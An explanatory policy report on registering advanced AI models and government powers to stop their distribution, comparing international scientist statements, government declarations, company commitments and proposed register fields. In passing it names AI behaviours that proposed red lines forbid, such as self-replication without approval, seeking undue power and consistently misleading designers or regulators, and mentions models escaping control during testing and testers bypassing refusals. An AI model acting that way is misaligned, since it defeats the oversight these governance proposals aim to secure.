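# National registration of advanced AI models and government powers to stop the distribution of dangerous ones

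## What registering a model means, and what stopping one involves

National registration of AI models requires developers to tell a government authority that they have built a model above a certain level of power, what kind of model it is and who is responsible for it. A power to stop a model is legal authority to suspend, restrict or withdraw it, or to block access to it. Governments already register and withdraw many hazardous products, and some scientists, lawyers and legislators want them to do the same with the most capable AI models. In a statement from Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, called for registration. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to take Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline.

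A government may keep a complete register of models without having the power to withdraw any of them, or have broad power to withdraw models without knowing which ones exist. The argument for starting with the register is that an authority needs to know whom to send an order to. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that officials knew only what companies chose to disclose, and so could not tell who was training the next models or who would get access to them. Some governments have since introduced reporting requirements, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still found that policymakers know little about how developers build, test and deploy most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally.

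### Weights, training runs and copies

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called the model's weights, and software adjusts them during training whenever the model makes a mistake. Developers store the weights in files, and anyone who has the files can run and alter the model. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama 3 model but not the training data and code, and outsiders could use and modify the model with the weights alone.

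Developers produce a model's weights in a training run. In the main phase, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own their chips and others rent them. When a developer rents, an authority can also question the company that supplies the chips.

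Laws often measure a training run by its compute, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 0.37 × 1.92. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. That is a typical figure for training a model with a billion parameters (roughly, weights). The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 such chips running without pause would take less than twelve days. Compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily, though the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

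A hosted model stays on the servers of its provider or a partner. When someone uses OpenAI's GPT-5 through ChatGPT, the question goes to a server and the answer comes back, but the user never receives the model's weights. ChatGPT is a product built around several models, and GPT-5 can also run inside other companies' products, so the distinction between model and product matters when officials draft an order.

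Llama 3, by contrast, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. If that gap holds, a capability that an authority can switch off at one provider today will probably soon be available in a downloadable model.

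If a hospital trains Llama 3 further on radiology reports, the result is a derivative, a model made by modifying another model's weights. Developers also often make derivatives of their own models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it was published and had grown to at least fifty by the time they wrote, so an order against "GPT-3" would have needed to specify which models it covered.

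Distillation complicates this further. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" without using the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. The student is not a derivative in the strict sense, and it keeps working after the teacher goes offline.

### Four duties

Public debate uses "registration" loosely, for at least four different legal duties.

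Registering a developer gives the authority a name, an address and somebody to hold responsible. McKernon and colleagues compare it to company registration, in which a firm names an agent to accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit or a public enforcement action. With only this information, officials can reach the company in an emergency but cannot tell which models it has or what those models can do.

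Registering a model records its name along with technical facts such as its size, its training compute and whether it is on the market. Officials can then work out which models a rule covers and check whether the developers have complied. The AI Act imposes a similar duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on such models, without delay, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains. Registration does not imply approval, and McKernon and colleagues want to keep it that way. They argued in 2024 that methods for testing and securing models were still immature, so mandatory standards or licences would slow releases while enforcing practices whose effects nobody yet understood well.

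Registration can still work much like licensing. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask their suppliers for proof of registration. They would also punish inadequate or deceptive disclosure with, at a minimum, removal from the register. Together, these rules mean that removing a model from the register makes it unlawful to deploy or use. The government's power to stop models therefore depends on the permitted grounds for removal. If inadequate or deceptive disclosure is the only ground, a dangerous model stays registered as long as its developer describes it fully and honestly. If the authority can also remove a model because it is dangerous, registration is very close to a revocable licence.

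The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. These reports can alert officials to harms that testing missed, and a register lets officials match each report to a particular model and look for similar ones. But incident reports tell them nothing about a model that has not failed yet, or whose failures the developer has not noticed. Receiving a report also does not give officials the right to suspend the model.

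Licensing shifts the burden to the developer, who must wait until the authority approves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes two points at which a government could require a licence. A licence for deployment resembles the rules for other high-risk activities, but it comes too late if someone steals or leaks the model beforehand. A licence for development could oblige the company to secure its models against theft and assess the risks before it begins a training run. Officials can refuse either kind, and licensing schemes normally include a way to take a product off the market when it falls short. However, officials must be able to judge the models, and developers are delayed while they do. A licensing requirement also has no force over a developer outside the country's jurisdiction, and revoking a licence does not bring back files that the holder has already published.

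### From the training run to the published file

An order to stop a model's distribution is useful only if whoever receives it can carry it out, and who can do that changes as the model spreads beyond its developer.

During training, an authority could direct the developer to halt the run, or direct the company that rents out the chips to cut it off. Control is most concentrated at this stage, because a frontier run needs so much hardware and few firms have it. But officials are also least likely to know about the model then. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public deployment, arguing that earlier entries would be less reliable and would burden developers with paperwork for experiments that never reach the public. They acknowledge that other industries register earlier: US manufacturers must register a pesticide before they start making it, and drug companies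 must register a new drug before clinical trials. Even with earlier registration, an authority could not stop runs abroad. Runs spread over several sites may increasingly be out of reach too, since Bengio and colleagues find that distributed training has made many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

Once training ends, staff usually work with the model for some time before any customer does. Only the developer can stop it at this stage, but if someone steals a copy of the weights, no order to the company can stop that copy. *Frontier AI Regulation* says that developers often deploy a model on a small scale first, with paid testers and their own employees, so "before deployment" is less clearly defined than legislators might assume. If models are registered only at public release, the register will not include those still in this phase.

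A hosted model is the easiest kind to stop. The provider runs every copy that the public can use, so an authority needs to address only one company. If the provider finds a dangerous capability, it can deny access until it has fixed the problem. This harms customers, including businesses that have built products on the model and lose them the same day. The order cannot undo what users have already taken away, such as code they generated, instructions they saved, or answers that somebody has used to train another model.

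Large cloud platforms often sell access to other firms' models, and the weights may then sit on the platform's machines. An order that names only the developer may not reach those copies unless the developer has kept a technical or contractual means of withdrawing them. It is safer to name the platforms too, but if the register lists only the developer, officials will have to identify them during the emergency. Platforms in other countries may also refuse to obey.

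The authority cannot fully stop a model's distribution once its weights have been published. It can tell the developer to take down the files, ask the websites that host copies to do the same, and forbid cloud companies to run the model for customers. But people who have already downloaded the model can still run it on their own machines, remove its safeguards by further training and share the modified versions. McKernon and colleagues write that an open model has no "single point of access" that anyone could deny. They conclude that regulators would have to verify the safety of open models before release, and to a higher standard than for closed ones. A government therefore makes its last fully effective decision about an open-weight model before publication, when it has the least evidence of how the model behaves in the world.

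### How other industries join a register to a power of removal

Medical devices in the United States are subject to all four duties, each separate from the others, and to a power of removal. Companies that make or distribute devices for the US market must generally register their premises with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every year and list their products. The FDA warns consumers that an entry in its database does not mean it has approved the company or the device, and that a firm breaks the law if it displays a "registration certificate" to suggest otherwise. Reports of injuries and malfunctions go into another database. Premarket review, which serves as a licence, is also a separate control, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* explains.

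A separate section of the statute covers removal. Manufacturers carry out almost all recalls voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. If a firm will not act, the agency can order it to stop distributing the device immediately, notify health professionals and tell them to stop using it. The agency must first offer the firm a chance to consult and find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. The firm may ask for a hearing, and the agency may later widen the order into a recall. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, these orders can also go to importers, distributors and retailers. Orders to stop an AI model may likewise need to reach cloud platforms as well as developers.

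A company that removes a medical device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA within ten working days, and the first item on the report is the company's registration number. In a recall, the company also tells the FDA how many direct customers received the product, and the strictest form of follow-up involves contacting every recipient. The provider of a hosted model could do something similar using its customer accounts, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no comparable list of who has them.

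The EU's chemicals law, REACH, gives its register more force. According to the European Commission's *REACH Regulation* page, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, identify the risks and explain how it manages them. Without registration, nobody may lawfully make or import the substance in such quantities. *The REACH Regulation*, a guide from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, calls this principle "No Data, no Market". Hadfield and colleagues propose something similar for AI models.

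Registration does not protect a substance from a later ban, though. The European Commission's *Restrictions* page describes a separate procedure in which a member state or the chemicals agency proposes a restriction, the public comments, two expert committees give opinions, and the Commission decides together with the member states. A restriction can apply to only some uses of a substance. In September 2024 the Commission restricted PFHxA, a persistent chemical used to repel water and grease, in rain jackets, pizza boxes and cosmetics, but not in semiconductors or batteries. A restriction can also cover substances that nobody had to register. An AI law could usefully do the same, since a model trained with too little compute to require registration may still turn out to be dangerous.

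REACH also has an emergency route, because consultations and committees are slow. A member state with good grounds to think urgent action is essential may provisionally restrict a substance and inform the European Commission, which has 60 days to decide whether to authorise the measure. If the Commission authorises it, the state has three months to prepare a proposal for an EU-wide restriction. The Commission counts only two uses of this route, both by France. It authorised France's measure against ammonium salts in cellulose insulation in 2013 and its measure against certain wood treated with creosote in 2019.

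## What international statements ask governments to do

On 31 October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists asked governments to keep a compulsory register of powerful AI models and to be able to shut such models down. They had met at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have since produced four more statements. Over the same years, governments have signed declarations and companies have made promises. None of these texts is legally binding, but legislators looking for clauses to adapt will probably start with them, and the clauses differ enough to produce quite different statutes.

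### Registration in the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and its statement is known by either place name. More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended, according to Tsinghua AIR, an AI research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and some of them signed. The nineteen signatories included the computer scientists who convened the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, as well as Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the American registry proposal of the same year.

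In the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models above a capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives". A law this broad would apply not only to developers but also to a cloud platform that sells access to a model or a hospital that runs a downloaded one, unless it let a single registration cover everyone downstream. The signatories did not settle whether it should. They wanted the register to show governments risks that officials currently cannot see, and for the same reason they asked governments to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. Monitoring data centres would help because a register alone lists only the developers who come forward.

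The Oxford signatories wanted governments to define clear red lines and immediately terminate any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. Crossing a line would "mandate" termination, so a regulator who found a violation would have to act. The signatories also asked governments to cooperate in building and keeping the capacity to terminate every copy, though it is doubtful that anyone could do this for an open-weight model.

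They also wanted developers to show regulators that their systems would not cross the lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The English and Chinese versions of the statement may give regulators different powers. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Berkeley research centre that helped to organise the meeting, prints both. Developers make their case "to regulators' satisfaction" in the English version and to obtain regulators' approval in the Chinese. The Chinese wording describes a licence. The English could mean the same, or it could mean that developers only have to submit a report, and that a regulator who finds it unconvincing cannot forbid anything. Russell took the stricter view at the launch, saying that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their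 systems".

Five months later, in Beijing, the scientists changed what they wanted governments to register. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls on governments to immediately begin registering models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Including training runs moves the duty to register earlier, when officials can still halt the work at a data centre. A compute threshold makes this practical, since nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. The statement no longer mentions sale, use, open-source copies or derivatives. Under this wording, a company that modifies somebody else's model would have to register the result only if the new model or the extra training passed a threshold in its own right.

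The Beijing statement also says that registration should give governments a view of the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Stemming distribution is a more modest aim than terminating all copies, and a more realistic one for files already in circulation. Because the levers also cover operation, they would apply to a model that a company uses only in-house. The statement does not limit them to models that have crossed a red line. A regulator could therefore act on other evidence of danger, though a developer who challenged the order in court would have more to dispute.

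The Oxford signatories had not defined the red lines, but the Beijing signatories proposed five. No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. None should take actions that unduly increase its own power, or substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

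The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, while the line on power-seeking forbids actions. A regulator could enforce a ban on an ability after a laboratory test, before the model had harmed anybody, but could enforce a ban on actions only after the model had acted, in a test or in the world. Legislators would also have to define "unduly" and "substantially" before a testing laboratory could apply them.

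The Beijing signatories proposed enforcing AI rules across borders by controlling market access. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its AI rules met global standards. This would put pressure on developers that foreign regulators cannot license. It would also require importing countries to agree on an auditor and to refuse useful products from any state that failed the audit. They might not refuse products from a large state.

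IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice in September, makes registration one item in a package for governments to negotiate. It proposes "emergency preparedness agreements", in which national AI safety authorities would commit to registration and disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (signs of danger, defined in advance, that trigger a response). An international body would ensure that every state adopted these measures as a minimum. The statement sets no threshold for registration and does not mention open-source models. The signatories asked governments only to "consider" the package, whereas in Beijing they had wanted registration immediately.

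The more demanding part of the Venice statement would require developers to make a safety case before deploying any model above a set capability threshold. A safety case is a quantitative analysis meant to convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. The signatories also wanted early-warning thresholds, at which a model might be approaching a red line. Above those, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it, which amounts to requiring a licence for each step.

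The Venice signatories asked states for authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, but did not repeat the demand to terminate all copies. They also suggested automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. Such checks suit a hosted model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. Futurism, a technology news site, found the statement relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. This is a practical problem for anyone drafting an emergency agreement, because officials cannot set a trigger for emergency action until someone has specified which events should count.

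### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises three demands from it: developers should have to evaluate and monitor advanced models, the international community should agree on verifiable red lines with a body to coordinate them, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, lists the same three. Neither account mentions registration, but this is weak evidence that the scientists had dropped it, since a summary may leave out a clause and Concordia AI thought that much of the statement echoed the earlier ones.

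Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang also signed the statement from the London dialogue of April 2026, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. The signatories asked for a power to delay the release of models. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability, and a model that passed one would be tested before deployment and, where warranted, released later. The full text, which Tsinghua AIR reproduced in *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Large-Scale Harm to Society* (2026), contains no request to register or terminate models. The signatories wanted the arrangement "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They did not define "legal compact", and the official Chinese translation uses a phrase closer to "legal contract". A parliament could impose such a compact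 by statute, or a ministry could negotiate it with a handful of companies.

The signatories thought delay was particularly important for open-weight models, whose release they called "irreversible". For models with dangerous biological knowledge, they suggested giving authorities early access for testing, under a tiered system like the one that grades laboratories by the pathogens they handle. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter such knowledge out of the training data. The London proposals depend on some form of notification, although the signatories did not request one, because an authority cannot ask for early access to a model it does not know exists.

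The London meeting dealt with a narrower subject than the earlier ones: the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Its signatories also described their measures against cyberattacks as illustrative and insufficient. Their statement therefore does not show that the scientists have given up on registration.

The London text, however, shows a problem with the earlier ones. Its signatories say some frontier systems can now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Those systems may have reached the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, or come close to it. The Oxford rule would then require governments to terminate them at once, which would also take them away from defenders. The London signatories instead wanted developers to verify users' identities and give trusted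 defenders early access, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had the same tool. A legislator who copies the Oxford rule should expect this problem with any ability that is useful to both attackers and defenders, and should probably give the regulator some discretion.

### What governments and companies have signed

Governments made their first joint declaration a day after the Oxford statement, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reports that 28 countries and governments signed, including the United States, China, India and the EU. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and agreed to support a network of scientific research on safety. They also noted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks.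 The governments accepted much of the scientists' assessment of the risks, but they did not promise to register models or acquire the power to stop them.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration about cooperation between their safety institutes and compatibility between their rules. Sixteen companies went further in a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This commitment is fairly strict on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they exceed those thresholds. The Venice signatories treated such voluntary commitments as a patchwork that governments could build on and harmonise.

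Concordia AI reports that 22 Chinese companies had signed a parallel set of promises by July 2025. They committed to have safety teams, carry out safety testing, secure data and infrastructure, and be transparent about their models. A revised version added a promise to prevent unspecified risks "in frontier fields". The companies' published accounts of what they do to keep these promises were still fairly generic.

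The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from firm commitments. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft of the summit statement as vague and lacking concrete actions. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final version.

China has set out its position mainly in its own documents. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) asks for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and for global cooperation to achieve this. According to Concordia AI, a more specific action plan issued a year later at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai called for emergency response, shared information about threats, ways to trace misuse and an "open source compliance system". But the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government,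 and no body was publicly identified to carry it out. The safety points in WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) again concern monitoring, emergency response and human control. An emergency response could include switching off a model, but the phrase is too general to authorise any particular official to do so.

Chinese diplomats have occasionally been blunter in speech. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). The Oxford signatories requested something similar a few months later. Zhang's remark isn't a binding commitment, though, and the phrase doesn't specify who would press the button or for which models.

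The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reported that more than 200 former heads of state, Nobel laureates, scientists and others had signed it at its launch. The signatories wanted the same thresholds to apply to every provider of advanced AI, which would correct the main weakness of the Seoul commitments. They left governments to decide how to enforce the agreement. In early October 2026, the deadline was less than three months away.

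The table compares the texts with the most definite wording.

| Text | Who signed | What it covers | Threshold | Open weights | What must be stoppable | Who enforces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford, 2023 | 19 scientists and governance experts | Creation, sale or use of models | Capability | Yes, including derivatives | Any system that crosses a red line, with all copies | National regulators, cooperating | None; recommends a compulsory register |
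| IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | Scientists, governance experts, some company leaders | Models and training runs | Compute or capability | No mention | Distribution and operation of dangerous models | National regulators, backed by an international audit and market access | None; recommends a compulsory register |
| IDAIS-Venice, 2024 | Scientists, governance experts, a former president | Model registration; safety cases | None for registration; capability for safety cases | No mention | Further training or deployment without an approved safety case, at the state's option | National authorities and an international body | None; proposes agreements between states |
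| IDAIS-London, 2026 | Scientists and governance experts | Frontier models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities | Cyber capability, set jointly by governments and developers | Yes, through delay and filtered training data | Release, for a time | Governments and developers | None; asks for a legal compact |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and governments | Frontier AI in general | None | No mention | Nothing specified | Nobody | Political declaration |
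| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at launch | Each signatory's own frontier models | Severe risk, as each company defines it | No separate rule | The company's own development or deployment | Each company | Voluntary promise |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | More than 200 public figures and scientists | Unacceptable AI risks | Shared red lines | No mention | Nothing specified | Governments, under an international agreement | None; asks for an agreement by the end of 2026 |

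### One case under four laws

Suppose a developer in one country publishes the weights of a capable model. A firm in a second country trains it further until it can break into company networks without human help, then rents it out through a cloud platform. Outside researchers discover this and tell the second country's AI authority.

If that country had copied the Oxford statement, the firm would have had to register its derivative when it created it, and the platform would have had to register too because it sells access. Officials would then know whom to contact, and once they found that the model had crossed a red line, they would have to order its termination. But the Oxford clause on registration covers "copies and derivatives", while the clause on termination covers only "copies". If the firm has modified the model again and is renting out several versions, it could argue that an order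 against one version does not cover the others. A drafter should define both terms and use them in both clauses.

Under a law based on the Beijing statement, the authority might not know the firm existed. Further training usually takes far less compute than the original run, so the derivative would have to be registered only if someone had tested it and found that it met the capability threshold. The authority would be in a stronger position after the researchers' report, because it could order the platform to stop running the model if there was evidence that the model was dangerous, without first proving that it had crossed a defined line. It could also choose a milder measure if defenders needed access. The threat to market access might eventually lead the first country to tighten its rules, but it would not affect the firm that week.

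A country that followed the Venice statement would have a contingency plan and counterparts abroad to alert. Whether it could shut the service down would depend on the plan, whose contents the statement leaves to the states. The first developer might also have had to make a safety case before releasing the model, and a convincing one would need to cover what other people could do with the weights. A law based on the London text would have delayed the release in the first country while testers examined the model. If they missed the danger, the London text adds no power to withdraw the model afterwards.

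The best parts of these texts fit together reasonably well. A statute could register derivatives, as the Oxford signatories wanted, and give the regulator the discretion and the power over models' operation found in the Beijing text. It could also require a delay like the one in the London text before a developer publishes weights. No single statement contains all of this, so copying one whole would be a mistake.

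### Why governments sign weaker texts

Part of the difference comes from how each kind of text is written. A scientist who signs a statement commits nobody else, and an expert can attend the meeting without signing. CHAI's list of the Oxford signatories gives a post for everyone except Karine Perset, an official at the OECD, which is an organisation of governments. The omission suggests that she signed in a private capacity. A declaration by 28 governments needs all 28 to agree, including the most reluctant, and each may later have to explain why it has not done what it promised.

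The same people also write differently depending on who brings them together. Bengio has signed all five IDAIS statements. He also chairs the government-backed *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition offers no specific policy recommendations, according to the Transformer article *Yoshua Bengio*. Scientists convened by Singapore's government in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which is meant to encourage investment in research. The restraint of such documents does not show that their contributors oppose registration.

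Governments also give their own reasons for softer wording, including economic growth. In July 2025 President Trump promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", as AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025) reported. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes US remarks at an international meeting in 2026 that again stressed adoption and growth. Economic growth is a serious argument against licensing but a much weaker one against registration, which need not delay a release. Despite its preference for light regulation, the US government has acted when it saw a danger, as with its order against Claude Fable 5 less than a year after Trump's promise.

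Many governments worry more about lacking access to AI than about having too much of it. Brookings reports that organisers of the same 2026 meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United Nations released remarks from Shanghai in which the speaker called for open models that developing countries can adapt and praised China's open-source strategy. The Oxford clause on copies and derivatives would burden these countries, because their companies are more likely to adapt a downloaded model than to train one from scratch, and each adaptation might need its own entry in the register. Legislators could avoid most of this burden by requiring registration of a derivative only when its maker has added a dangerous capability or removed a safeguard.

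Another reason is sovereignty, which China particularly emphasizes. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives development and security equal importance and asks companies that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to. A government that holds this view has good grounds to resist the international audits in the Beijing statement. But the same principle supports a national power to stop distribution, because the ministry also wants foreign suppliers to obey local law and accept local jurisdiction. A country could register and suspend foreign models on its own territory without giving up control over its domestic rules.

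Governments may also mean different things by the same words. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke about the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among scholars of Chinese technology policy, identifies this as his first known mention of that risk. One contributor doubted that he meant "losing control" in the sense safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal used a wider idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement and power. A promise to keep AI under human control could therefore lead one government to require an off switch and another to limit how much its officials rely on AI.

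*Governments Must Act Immediately to Govern AI in the Public Interest* (2026), signed by former leaders and scientists, rejects the claims that the technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical rivalry matters more than public safety. It was published by The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen. None of these claims is a reason to have no register. But rivalry does give a government reason to hesitate before promising to stop its own companies' best models if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same.

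The Venice signatories wanted research into verification so that states could check one another's declarations of large training runs. Dong, a Tsinghua scholar, argues for such research in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. She thinks scientists could work out which capabilities to test and how to check them without exposing model weights or trade secrets. She expects the matter to remain political, because somebody still has to decide where the red lines go.

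## What the main proposals would put in a national register

The IDAIS statements do not specify what a developer would have to file. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed the Oxford statement, had started to work this out a few months earlier with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. She has since worked with other co-authors to expand the idea from a short commentary into an eleven-part design.

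In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed registering models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had just shown a sharp rise in ability. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. They would keep the model and the data themselves, so a breach of the register would expose only the descriptions. In the United States, the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the office. Hadfield and colleagues thought existing laws, including export control laws, might let it start work before Congress passed a new one.

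They expected that most or all of the companies that complied would mean no harm. The register would also help officials deal with companies that didn't comply, because evading such a light requirement would give investigators a reason to look more closely, though officials would first have to notice the company.

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, published the full design in 2024. They asked only for information that served one of the register's purposes, such as monitoring models or enforcing rules, and developers already have most of it. They wanted civil servants rather than contractors to run the register so that the state would build its own expertise. They also worried about conflicts of interest, citing the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

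### What a developer reports

An entry begins with the developer's legal name, company number, address and emergency contacts. It also gives the name of the model family, a unique name for each version, the release date and whether the version is still on the market. With these details, an official who needs a model switched off outside working hours can find out whom to call and name the exact versions in the order. Foreign ownership and major customers are listed only as possible extras. An authority planning a shutdown would probably want to know the major customers too, so that it can warn them.

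The developer then states whether users can get the weights, the training data or the source code, and on what terms. An official can use this to tell whether an order to one company could stop the model's distribution or whether copies are already beyond that company's control.

Under this proposal, the register would list the total capacity of the computers that trained and run the model, and the names of any cloud providers, so that officials could send an order to the providers as well as the developer. It would leave out the locations of data centres, which could help a saboteur or a spy.

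The developer reports three numbers that describe the model's scale: its parameters, its training compute and the number of tokens in its training data. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one request, so the developer reports both the total and the average number in use. The compute figure includes later fine-tuning. Officials can use these numbers to work out which rules apply and to compare models. However, compute is a poor measure for comparing models of different ages. By some estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving every eight or nine months, so an official who compared a new model with a two-year-old one by compute alone would underrate the new one.

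The developer also reports the types of data used in training, choosing from a list that includes text, images, video, biological data and data on the toxicity of chemicals. Biosecurity officials could use these answers to decide which developers to question.

Each entry would describe the model's architecture, which is how the network's components fit together. It would give the general type, the number and kinds of layers, and whether the model can look things up in an external store. If researchers found a weakness in one kind of architecture, officials could search for other models of that kind. This is probably the least useful field. The paper acknowledges that regulators would find the descriptions hard to verify and that developers might keep them vague.

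Under the security heading, the developer would explain how it protects the model's weights, training data and source code. The paper recommends that governments adopt a standard scale for this, such as the security levels for model weights devised by RAND, an American research institute. Officials could then see which models a foreign intelligence service could steal most easily.

The evaluations field holds the results of any tests the developer has run, including successful attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Officials can compare developers and notice when one has found a danger that the others never looked for. But the proposal does not require any particular test, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. Legislators could easily correct this by listing the main dangers and requiring developers to state whether they tested for each one.

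The last two fields cover the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release. The developer describes in a few plain sentences what the model does and what other major uses came up during development, which would help a health or energy regulator find the models relevant to it. The developer also lists the safety metrics it tracks, the level at which it reacts, what it then does and when it tells the government. If no incident reports arrive, officials can use this information to judge whether the developer would have noticed an incident.

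The table shows an entry for an invented Model A. Its size is below the general thresholds that McKernon and colleagues suggested in 2024, so it has to be registered only because tests show that it makes cyberattacks easier.

| Field | Entry for Model A |
|---|---|
| Developer | Developer A, Inc.; company number, address and 24-hour emergency line; family "Model A", version A-1; not yet on the market |
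| Open-source status | Closed: users cannot get the weights, training data or source code |
| Parameters | 400 billion in total; 400 billion in use on average |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning |
| Training data | 30 trillion tokens; text, computer code and images; no specialised biological or chemical data |
| Architecture | Transformer (the usual design for language models) with 120 layers; accepts text and images, produces text; no external store |
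| Hardware | Clusters with a capacity of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; trained at Cloud B, offered to customers through Clouds B and C |
| Security | Weights encrypted; 40 employees have access; outside audit against the RAND levels in progress |
| Evaluations | Helped novices complete 6 of 20 network break-ins, against 1 of 20 without it; testers got past its refusals in 3% of attempts; no test of self-replication |
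| Functions | Answers questions, writes text and code; can also find flaws in software |
| Monitoring | Tracks requests that resemble attacks; reviews an account after five in a day; reports serious incidents to the authority within 24 hours |

Officials who read this entry would know to send an emergency order to Clouds B and C as well as to Developer A. They would also see that nobody had tested whether the model could copy itself, an ability covered by one of the Beijing red lines.

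### Filing and updating an entry

The developer has to file before it gives the public access to the model, either directly or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do harm before then if it escapes control during testing or somebody steals it. In the long run they want regulators to see models during development, but they think this would take much more government infrastructure and more cooperation from developers.

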